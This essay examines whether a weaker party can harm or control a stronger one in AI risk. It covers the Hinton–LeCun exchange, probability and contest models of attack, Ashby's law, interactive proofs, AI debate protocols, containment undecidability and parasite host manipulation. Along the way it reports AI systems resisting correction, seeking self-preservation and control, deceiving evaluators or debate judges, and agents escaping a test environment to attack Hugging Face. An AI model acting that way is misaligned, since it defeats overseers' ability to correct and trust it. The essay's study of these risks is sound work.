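# Can a weaker agent harm or control a more powerful one? The asymmetry argument in AI risk

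## What the argument claims, and in which direction

People who debate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask whether a weaker party can harm or control a stronger one. "The asymmetry argument" is a convenient name for the family of arguments that start from this question, though there is no standard statement of them. The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton usually puts it as a question. On the Big Technology podcast, he asked how many examples people know of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and the host, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero." *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reproduces the exchange.

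Hinton has made this point for more than a decade. In 2015, after a talk at the Royal Society in London, a reporter asked him whether people could control an AI. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he conceded the case of a baby and its mother but said that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect AI before 2070 at that time. By December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he put the chance of AI smarter than people at 50% within roughly four to 19 years. His forecast had moved by decades while the argument had hardly moved at all. He still knew of few examples, and the baby was the only good one. (He has since built a proposal on it, that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, and he repeated it in Tenerife in October 2026,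 as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reported.)

One clear counterexample refutes the premise that there are no examples, but not the premise that there are few. An argument from the second premise relies on a track record, so its strength depends on which cases belong in that record.

Hinton's critics have mostly replied with examples. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed to political, business and military leaders, whose staff and advisers are often smarter than they are. In *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré quotes him asking why people should feel threatened by leading smarter machines when they lead smarter people without trouble. His premise has some support. The World Economic Forum's *Why you might be more intelligent than your boss* (2015) describes a meta-analysis led by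 Timothy Judge that found only a weak link between intelligence and leadership. But Hinton qualified his own example in the Nobel Prize interview, noting that a mother and a baby do not differ much in intelligence and that evolution had to do a lot of work to let the baby control the mother. Leaders and their advisers do not differ much in intelligence either, at least compared with the gap Hinton has in mind.

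Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, offers a case with a wider gap. Nation states and large corporations are superhuman in the sense that they pool many people's skills and can do things no individual can, and people have mostly steered them to human benefit. More importantly, Bowkis concedes that people have managed this only by getting a similarly powerful body to apply rewards and penalties, as when states impose sanctions or the European Union legislates against social media companies. Hinton's claim is therefore false if taken literally, but an individual citizen still needs a strong ally to control a more powerful body.

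The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, objects that Hinton relies very heavily on machines being "more intelligent" than people while using the word loosely. "Control" is also used loosely and can mean anything from stopping a machine once to governing it for years. Because the two sides use these words differently, more examples will not settle the dispute.

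### Models, agents and misaligned systems

An AI model is a trained neural network. People write a program that tells the network how to learn, and the network then finds structure in large amounts of data. Nobody programmed the resulting system, as Hinton stressed in the Nobel Prize interview, and nobody knows exactly how it works. A language model is an AI model that produces text.

An AI agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains how surrounding software, or "scaffolding", can turn a language model into an agent. At each step, the scaffolding gives the model a text that includes the goal and uses the model's output as the next action. The paper counts a system as agentic if it has options for acting on the world, prefers some outcomes to others, and is intelligent enough to choose well among its options. It argues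 that removing any one of these properties would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Coding agents are a familiar example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions Anthropic's Claude Code, which can read code, edit files and run commands.

A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend, and tests may not reveal this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists, among other risks, agents that behave safely during evaluation but pursue other objectives in deployment, and agents that resist correction or acquire resources beyond their intended scope. "Superintelligence" means an AI system smarter than people.

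### Attack and oversight

Two arguments draw on the same stock of examples, and they run in opposite directions.

In the attack direction, an AI system with few resources harms or takes over a much larger human world. The system owns no land or weapons and runs on other people's computers. It need not be misaligned, because a person may be directing it. For example, Hinton said in his Nobel Prize interview that he fears AI will make it easy to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos".

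In the oversight direction, people keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Humans are the weaker party here, although they start with nearly all the money, computers and legal authority.

Hinton argued in both directions at one conference in August 2026. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports his reply to people who say that defenders against cyberattacks may have more resources than attackers. He said that the attacker has to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. At the same event, he said that humans will not keep control of superintelligent systems simply by outthinking them. The weaker party wins in the first remark and loses in the second. The remarks are consistent because the attacker lacks resources while the humans lack intelligence, and the two have different tasks. For the same reason, an example that supports one remark may have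 no bearing on the other.

The attack and oversight directions are easy to confuse in the case of computer worms. At the 2015 Royal Society meeting, The New Yorker reported, an audience member told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people cannot control even basic worms, so they should not expect to contain an AI. A worm has almost no general capability, yet it can damage networks run by very clever people. That is alarming in the attack direction. It does not show, in the oversight direction, that people could control a superintelligence, because a worm that damages a large company's network does not gain control of the company.

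### Four outcomes

A weaker party might achieve any of four things, in rough order of difficulty:

- **Harm:** to damage the stronger party or something it values.
- **Disable:** to stop a system from working without gaining the use of it.
- **Redirect:** to make a system do one particular thing that serves the weaker party.
- **Lasting control:** to be able to set and correct what a system does across many situations, even if it would prefer otherwise.

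A teenager can harm a city bus company by throwing a stone through a bus window. She can disable a bus by letting the air out of its tyres. With more nerve, she can redirect a bus down her street by phoning the driver, pretending to be the dispatcher and reporting a closed road. Lasting control would mean deciding where the buses go next month and next year. She would have to know where they are, notice when a driver ignores her, have some hold over the driver's pay, and keep all this up while the company tries to get rid of her.

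Her stone doesn't help with any of this. If anything, it sets her back, because the company puts up a fence, and after the false phone call the drivers start ringing the depot to check. The harm is done once the glass breaks, but control has to survive the other side's response. An attacker can also choose when and where to act, while anyone who wants lasting control has to cope with times and places the other side chooses.

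The order is only rough, since a good lie may redirect a bus more easily than a teenager could stop a whole fleet. The large step is to lasting control, in both directions of the argument. "An AI system could harm or take over the human world" combines two claims that need very different evidence. Serious harm may require only one hole in somebody's defences. A takeover is lasting control of people by an AI system, and it has to hold against people who resist. Hinton's remark about the attacker who needs one success supports the claim about harm but gives little support to the claim about takeover. The stakes also differ. In an interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton said that people get no second chance if AI takes over, while a company can recover from a great many broken windows.

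The distinction also clarifies the most pessimistic claim in the oversight direction. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control" more intelligent ones. This is compatible with people disabling a superintelligence on a particular occasion. The paper supports its pessimism partly by reducing AI safety to perfect security for every computer system, which is impossible. That reduction seems too quick. It assumes that a single failure is enough to lose control, but that depends on what the system can reach when the failure happens.

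### Three respects of weakness

"Weaker", like "control", is imprecise. One party can be weaker than another in resources, meaning the people, money, weapons, computing power and legal authority it commands. It can be weaker in general capability, meaning how well it performs across many kinds of task. Or it can be weaker in skill at the particular task that decides the contest.

Many supposed victories of the weak over the strong involve a party that was stronger in the particular area where the two sides met. A burglar has less money than the bank, but he is better with the lock on the back door than anyone the bank has on duty. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that humans are physically weaker than tigers and gorillas and yet now decide whether those species survive. The paper credits humans' greater cognitive abilities, and it warns that AI systems with greater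 abilities still could disempower humans in turn. Daniel Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover, and their case raises the same question of where they were strong. Such cases show that a large total of resources will not save a party whose opponent can choose where to compete, but they do not show that a party can win while being worse at everything that affects the outcome.

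*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that people should be extremely cautious about building agents much more intelligent than themselves, and compares people to chimpanzees deciding whether to build humans. But it also says that human control over other species has limits, and that it is debatable whether "intelligence" is the best explanation for that control, even if the term includes accumulated culture and technology.

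Oversight usually depends on someone judging whether the more capable party is doing good and honest work. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which this judgment fails. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply. He can hold interviews, set work trials and ask for references, but he cannot tell a candidate who has his interests at heart from one who is good at seeming to. He is the weaker party in this judgment even though he owns the company. LeCun's leader is in a better position, because she can usually tell when an adviser is talking nonsense, or can ask another adviser. Much of the disagreement about oversight is over whether humanity will be more like the child or the leader.

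| Case | Weaker party | Weaker in | What the weaker party has on its side | Outcome at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a large organisation | The attacker | Resources | Skill at one weak spot, and the choice of when to strike | Harm |
| Leader and smarter advisers | The leader | General capability | Legal authority, pay, other advisers | Lasting control |
| Citizens and a large corporation | The citizens | Resources and general capability | A state or the European Union, if it will act | Lasting control, in part |
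| Child heir and hired managers | The child | General capability and skill at judging candidates | Ownership | Lasting control |
| People and a superintelligence | The people | General capability, and perhaps skill at judging its work | Most resources at the start, and a say in how it is built | Lasting control |

Control can also pass to the more capable party without any attack. AI Impacts describes one way this could happen in its list of arguments for existential risk from AI. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems can also often take decisions that nobody handed over, because they are good at manipulating situations. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans no longer control the future, and it goes badly by human standards. The argument may also work if the systems are only cheaper or faster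 than people, and no better at thinking. The main counterargument on the same page is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" for them. Route planners are evidence that people can stay in charge of something more skilled than they are at a given task, but a route planner has no general capability, and its owner soon notices if it makes a serious mistake.

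The table's last row shows an advantage that chimpanzees never had over humans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that humans will be able to control many aspects of how the new agents come into being. LeCun is optimistic for this reason. The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his view that the urge to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that designers will make AI like a brilliant staff member who has no wish to be the boss. Hinton doubts that designers will have that choice. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his prediction that any smart agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, whatever goal it started with. Examples of the weak governing the strong do little to settle this disagreement, because in most of them the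 weaker party did not make the stronger one. States and corporations are exceptions, but unlike AI, they are made up of people.

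## Mathematical results on attack and supervision by a weaker party

People often disagree about which side in a historical example was really weaker. A mathematical model avoids that problem because whoever writes it has to state each side's advantages in advance. Its conclusions hold only where its assumptions do, so the assumptions deserve most of the attention. Models of attack show how an attacker with few resources can damage a defender with far more. On supervision, computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can catch a much stronger party cheating, but also that no checker can correctly sort every program into safe or dangerous.

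### Many entry points

Hinton's remark that an attacker has to succeed only once, which Egan reported, rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose an organisation has n entry points, such as passwords, servers and suppliers, and each has a probability p of failing against a given attacker. A single entry point holds with probability 1 − p. If the entry points fail independently, all of them hold with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is

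1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each entry point has a 1% chance of failing (p = 1%), the chance that at least one fails is 63% with 100 entry points and 99% with 500. To bring the total risk for 500 entry points down to 1%, the organisation would have to cut the failure rate of each to about one in 50,000.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a more extreme version, the "weakest-link" model. Each citizen of an island builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest dike, so that dike sets the protection everyone gets, and money spent on raising the others is wasted. The probability formula is less extreme because every entry point adds some risk, but the total can still never be lower than the risk at the worst one. Suppose 99 entry points each fail with probability 0.1% and one fails with probability 20%. The total risk is 28%. Making the 99 good ones perfect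 would lower it only to 20%, while bringing the bad one up to the standard of the rest would lower it to just under 10%. A defender with a large budget who doesn't know which entry point is the bad one may therefore spend a lot and reduce the risk only a little.

The 63% figure assumes that the entry points fail independently, which is often untrue. If all 100 run the same software and fail only when an attacker finds a flaw in it, they all fail together. The chance of a break-in is then 1%, but the break-in is much worse because every entry point opens at once. At the other extreme, if one failure always ruled out the others, the chance of a break-in would be 100%. Without knowing how the failures are related, we can say only that the chance is between 1% and 100%.

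The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If being noticed ends the attack, the attacker has to stay hidden after every failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%, however many entry points there are.

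Many real attacks also need several successes in a row. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, recount how AI agents left an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through the one component with limited internet access, a weakest link in Hirshleifer's sense. But they did so by exploiting several previously unknown vulnerabilities in sequence. When an attack needs every step to work, the probabilities of the steps multiply, which favours the defender.

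### What extra spending buys

The weakest-link model explains why some spending is wasted, but not how much an advantage in spending is worth overall. For that, economists often use a contest function, which Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. If the weaker side spends x and the stronger side spends y, the weaker side wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive spending is. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss, whatever anyone spends. At m = 1 it is a raffle in which each pound buys one ticket, and as m grows further the bigger spender becomes almost certain to win. A side outspent ten to one wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^m).

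| Decisiveness of spending (m) | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of at least one win in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 94% |
| 1 | 9% | 61% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the contests are independent and that the ratio stays at ten to one in each. Nobody can determine m in advance, but it is presumably low where surprise or a hidden flaw can decide a contest, and high where each side can see and match what the other is doing. People who expect defenders to be safe because they have more money are assuming a high m, often without saying so.

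The formula counts only resources, not skill. If the attacker is so skilled that each pound does as much as ten of the defender's, the odds are even at any positive value of m. AI that makes hacking cheaper can raise the effective spending of both sides, but the odds change only if it multiplies one side's spending by more than the other's.

Suppose the weaker side must win all ten contests to gain lasting control, because the stronger side keeps fighting back. At m = 0.5, its chance of doing so is less than one in a million, compared with a 94% chance of winning at least one. That estimate is too low if early wins bring resources, since the ratio then shifts in the winner's favour. Anyone who argues that an AI could take over has to show that early wins have an effect like this.

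### Ashby's law of requisite variety

People who want to keep control of a more capable AI system face a similar problem, since they need a response to whatever the system does. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), worked out how many responses a regulator needs. In his law of requisite variety, a regulator sees a disturbance and chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, then a regulator with R possible responses to D possible disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D / R.

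Here is an example with 12 disturbances and three responses. The letters are outcomes.

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | Response 1 | A |
| 2 | C | A | B | Response 2 | A |
| 3 | B | C | A | Response 3 | A |
| 4 | D | E | F | Response 1 | D |
| 5 | F | D | E | Response 2 | D |
| 6 | E | F | D | Response 3 | D |
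| 7 | G | H | I | Response 1 | G |
| 8 | I | G | H | Response 2 | G |
| 9 | H | I | G | Response 3 | G |
| 10 | J | K | L | Response 1 | J |
| 11 | L | J | K | Response 2 | J |
| 12 | K | L | J | Response 3 | J |

No letter appears twice in the column for any one response, so each response leads to a given outcome for at most one disturbance. With three responses, at most three of the 12 disturbances can end in the same outcome, so there must be at least 12 / 3 = 4 different outcomes. Even an overseer who chooses perfectly ends up with A, D, G or J, depending on the disturbance. She would need 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

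Suppose the disturbances are an AI system's possible actions, and the responses are what its overseer might do about them. The law then seems to support Hinton's pessimism, because a more capable system has more possible actions than its overseer has responses.

However, the overseer can shrink the list of disturbances before the system acts. If cutting its network connection removes disturbances 4 to 12, her three responses are enough to get outcome A every time. This is called containment, and its drawback is that some of the nine disturbances she ruled out may have been useful. She can also decide which differences between outcomes matter. If A, D, G and J are all acceptable, she doesn't need to narrow them to one. A bank, for example, doesn't need to control every word its chatbot uses, as long as the chatbot never moves a customer's money without permission.

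The assumption behind Ashby's law may also be false. A circuit breaker can only cut the power, but this produces the same outcome for thousands of different faults. An off switch for an AI system would work the same way if someone notices the problem in time and the system can't interfere with the switch. So Ashby's law rules out fine control over everything a more varied system does, but a less varied controller may still be able to keep that system away from a few disasters.

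### Checking a prover that nobody trusts

Ashby's overseer can at least see which disturbance she faces, but someone overseeing a more capable AI system may not be able to tell whether its work is right. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name of interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover must have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

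The standard example concerns graphs, meaning sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. It is easy to prove that two graphs are isomorphic, because the prover only has to show the relabelling. Proving that they are not isomorphic seems much harder. With 20 points there are more than two quintillion relabellings to rule out, and nobody has found a method that works on all graphs in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this:

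1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs the shuffled one came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so a prover that falsely claims they differ can only guess which one was shuffled, and it passes each round with probability one half. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

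This is a better reply to Hinton than most of the historical examples. The verifier is weaker both in general capability and at the particular task, since it couldn't compare the graphs itself. It can still check the prover's answer because it holds a secret that the prover can't work out, however intelligent it is. But the verifier can only trust one answer to one question, and it has no control over what the prover does next.

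Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, meaning that these two classes contain the same problems. IP contains the problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. Shamir's method turns a claim into a statement about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random values. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few values, so the verifier almost always catches a false claim.

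### Debate between two AI systems

Interactive proofs require questions in exact mathematical form, and few of the questions people want to ask an AI system have that form. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method for ordinary questions, with a second AI system in place of the coin tosses. The two systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. To analyse the idea, the paper replaces the human with any polynomial-time procedure. Such a judge can settle problems in P, the ones solvable in polynomial time, unaided, and problems in NP if it only has to check a proposed answer. Each further round of reply and counter-reply may add harder problems. If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle everything in PSPACE, the same class that Shamir reached with one prover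 and random tests.

One example is counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576, and the judge has no time to count them. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 82,026. She must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks the part with the error, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

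*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge of a debate needs to read very little. In one example, a computation consists of s elementary yes-or-no operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion operations. More generally, the paper proves that if debate can settle a problem efficiently at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

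All this assumes that Bob can find the error. Irving and colleagues stated this assumption as their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said experiments would have to settle whether it holds in practice, and called the results about complexity classes only analogies.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with the main objection to debate, obfuscated arguments, which they raised in 2020. The dishonest debater builds a long and complicated argument, and the honest debater can't give a short rebuttal. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that the number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters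 that she is wrong but doesn't find the factors. She then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob, the honest debater, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. The security of a widely used form of encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick a range where Alice is right, and the judge will side with her. This problem didn't arise in the original theory because it assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power.

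*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already presented debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works, and the judge would lose much of the benefit of looking at one disputed step.

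The 2025 reply, prover-estimator debate, gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim too. At the last level, a human judges the claim directly. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she was right about the direction.

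Suppose Alice makes four claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error falls to about 6 points, and her reward falls with it. Alice stops benefiting from an obfuscated argument because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward this way with somewhat more computation than she uses. The extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each split. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten, so each split must have few claims.

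The method also requires an honest Alice to make a stable argument, because Bob can defeat a fragile one by casting a little doubt on each of its parts. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Bob would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the answer, so ρ = 4. A chain of reasoning that collapses if any one of 100 steps is wrong has ρ = 100. In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice can count on a payoff of 1 / ρ^(d + 1). Even with rho = 4 and five levels, this is only 1/4,096, and Bob's estimates have to be precise enough that their errors don't outweigh it.

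The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This failure is safe, but it may exclude much of the work for which people want an AI system more capable than themselves. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

### Is containment impossible?

Debate helps an overseer judge a particular answer, but an overseer may also want to know whether a system will do harm before running it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general method can determine this in advance.

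Their argument starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. No program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor would be wrong about that program.

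For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and conclude that no procedure can guarantee its containment.

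The proof is sound, but its conclusion is much weaker than the title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can often predict what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it to be checked, and they could in principle build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. In an earlier version of the article, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues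 also noted that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident in practice that nothing terrible will follow, but they doubted that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

An overseer doesn't have to classify every program, because she can refuse any she can't certify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and propose building AI systems from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that the system always stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that such an overseer can avoid approving any unsafe program, but will always refuse some safe ones. For example, she might have to refuse a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something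 forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 250 years.

Linux already uses a gatekeeper like this for small programs called eBPF extensions, admitting only those it can prove safe. Such gatekeepers can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest such rule, which admits a system only if it contains no forbidden operation, on tiny model systems that he could classify completely. The rule admitted 72% of the safe systems with three internal states but only 47% of those with five.

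The difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the overseer. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe, and running a program for 128 steps was enough to expose every unsafe one that he could identify. He then tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program built to consult that gatekeeper and do the opposite of what it predicted. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time allowed gave the right answer. Someone overseeing a misaligned system that writes its own code can therefore take little reassurance from the result for random programs. She can still protect herself by refusing every program that hasn't been proven safe. This rule stays reliable whoever writes the programs, and a hostile author can at most waste her time.

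The weaker party can also leave the search for a proof to the stronger one and check the result, as in an interactive proof. In "proof-carrying code", each program comes with a proof of its safety, which the receiver checks with a simple mechanical procedure. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) favours this approach for AI, because no fixed checker can certify every safe case on its own.

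It works less well for the AI system itself. Nobody designed today's large neural networks to be easy to verify, and an overseer who refused everything she couldn't certify would have to refuse the model along with its programs. Testing can't certify the model either. As Kang and Kim put it, one working exploit proves that a system is unsafe, while no number of failed attacks proves that it is safe. They also proved that a cleverer search doesn't remove this limit. Any flaw the search finds is real, but any search that stops after a set number of attempts will pass infinitely many unsafe programs.

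### Claims that nobody can state precisely

A proof applies only to what has been formally defined. Alfonseca and colleagues represent harm as a single instruction called HarmHumans(), and Pérez-Acle represents it as an operation called BAD. Real programs contain no such instruction. A system that sends an email performs the same operation whether the email books a dentist's appointment or defrauds a pensioner of her savings.

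*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification from validation, as engineers do. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. The theorems about gatekeepers concern verification. An overseer could prove that a system follows a rule and still have chosen the wrong rule, or described the machine incorrectly when she set up the proof.

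Debate comes closer to ordinary questions, because its judge can be a person and the question can be in plain language. But the theorems treat the judge's verdicts on the smallest questions as correct by definition. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, and they didn't know whether human judges are good enough for debate to work. Splitting a question up also helps less when the pieces are as hard to judge as the whole. Two debaters can narrow a dispute about a budget down to one wrong figure, but it is much less clear that they could narrow down a dispute about whether a new law would be good for the country in 30 years.

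Whether these results help a weaker overseer depends on what she wants to know. She can demand a proof that a program never writes outside a certain folder, and refuse to run it without one. But the child who inherits a company wants to know which candidate cares about his interests, and nobody has yet defined that precisely enough to prove it.

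## Parasites and infants that steer stronger organisms

Some parasites change the behaviour of much more complex animals, even though they cannot check what their hosts intend. Biologists call this host manipulation when the change helps the parasite reproduce. It seems to be a good answer to Hinton's question about examples, because a virus or a fungus has no brain, but a convincing case needs evidence that the parasite causes the change and that the change helps the parasite spread. Sick animals often behave oddly, and the odd behaviour may help a parasite by accident.

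### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. In rats, it forms brain cysts that may last for life. Rats avoid the smell of cat urine, and laboratory rats still do so after hundreds of generations without cats. A parasite that weakened this fear would make its hosts easier to catch, so it might reach cats more often.

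Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000) reported in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* that infected rats lost their aversion to the smell of cats and that some were drawn to it. Webster (2025) describes the test in *Who makes the decisions?* Each rat spent a ten-hour night in an outdoor pen two metres square, with a different smell in each corner: its own bedding, plain wood chips, cat urine and rabbit urine. The rabbit urine showed how rats react to a mammal that doesn't hunt them. The team moved the smells around between tests and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats were infected.

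Webster thinks the change is specific to cats rather than a symptom of general illness. Infected rats held the same social rank and mated as often as uninfected ones, and in several studies they reacted normally to the smell of rabbits, dogs, mink and foxes. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) suggest a mechanism in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*. They found that in infected rats, cat odour activated brain areas involved in sexual arousal.

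In mice the effect looks much less specific. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (2020), Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues first tested infected mice with bobcat urine alone. The mice were attracted to it, as the theory predicts, but this test couldn't show whether the attraction was specific to cats. When given a choice of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own smell, infected mice spent more time than healthy ones near the fox and guinea pig smells and showed no particular interest in the bobcat's. They also spent more time near an anaesthetised rat, which is a predator of mice, and readily touched an experimenter's hand. Mice with more cysts tended to show larger changes. Boillat and colleagues concluded that inflammation in the brain makes infected mice less fearful in general.

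Webster and others reply that mice are a poor test, because the parasite makes them much sicker than it makes rats. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, a review by Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), partly supports them. It reports that milder strains of the parasite tend to produce specific effects in genetically varied rats, while virulent strains produce broad ones in inbred mice.

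Results in rats also conflict. *Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals* (Abdulai-Saiku, Hegde and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments from a Singapore laboratory that had previously found the usual loss of fear. During construction of a building across the road, infected rats avoided bobcat urine more than healthy rats did. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the first experiment, with 15 rats. In the second, with 19, the share of time spent near the urine was 16 percentage points lower for infected rats than for healthy ones (95% confidence interval about 4 to 29 points). After construction ended, the laboratory saw the usual loss of fear again. The construction may not have caused the reversal. With only seven to ten rats in each group, it could have been due to chance, and much of this literature relies on small groups.

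Johnson and Koshy (2020), in *Latent Toxoplasmosis Effects on Rodents and Humans*, describe rodent studies that found a change in fear and several that found none. In one experiment, infected rats lost their fear of cat urine but kept their fear of cat fur. The studies used different parasite strains, animals, tests and intervals between infection and testing, so both failed and successful replications are hard to interpret.

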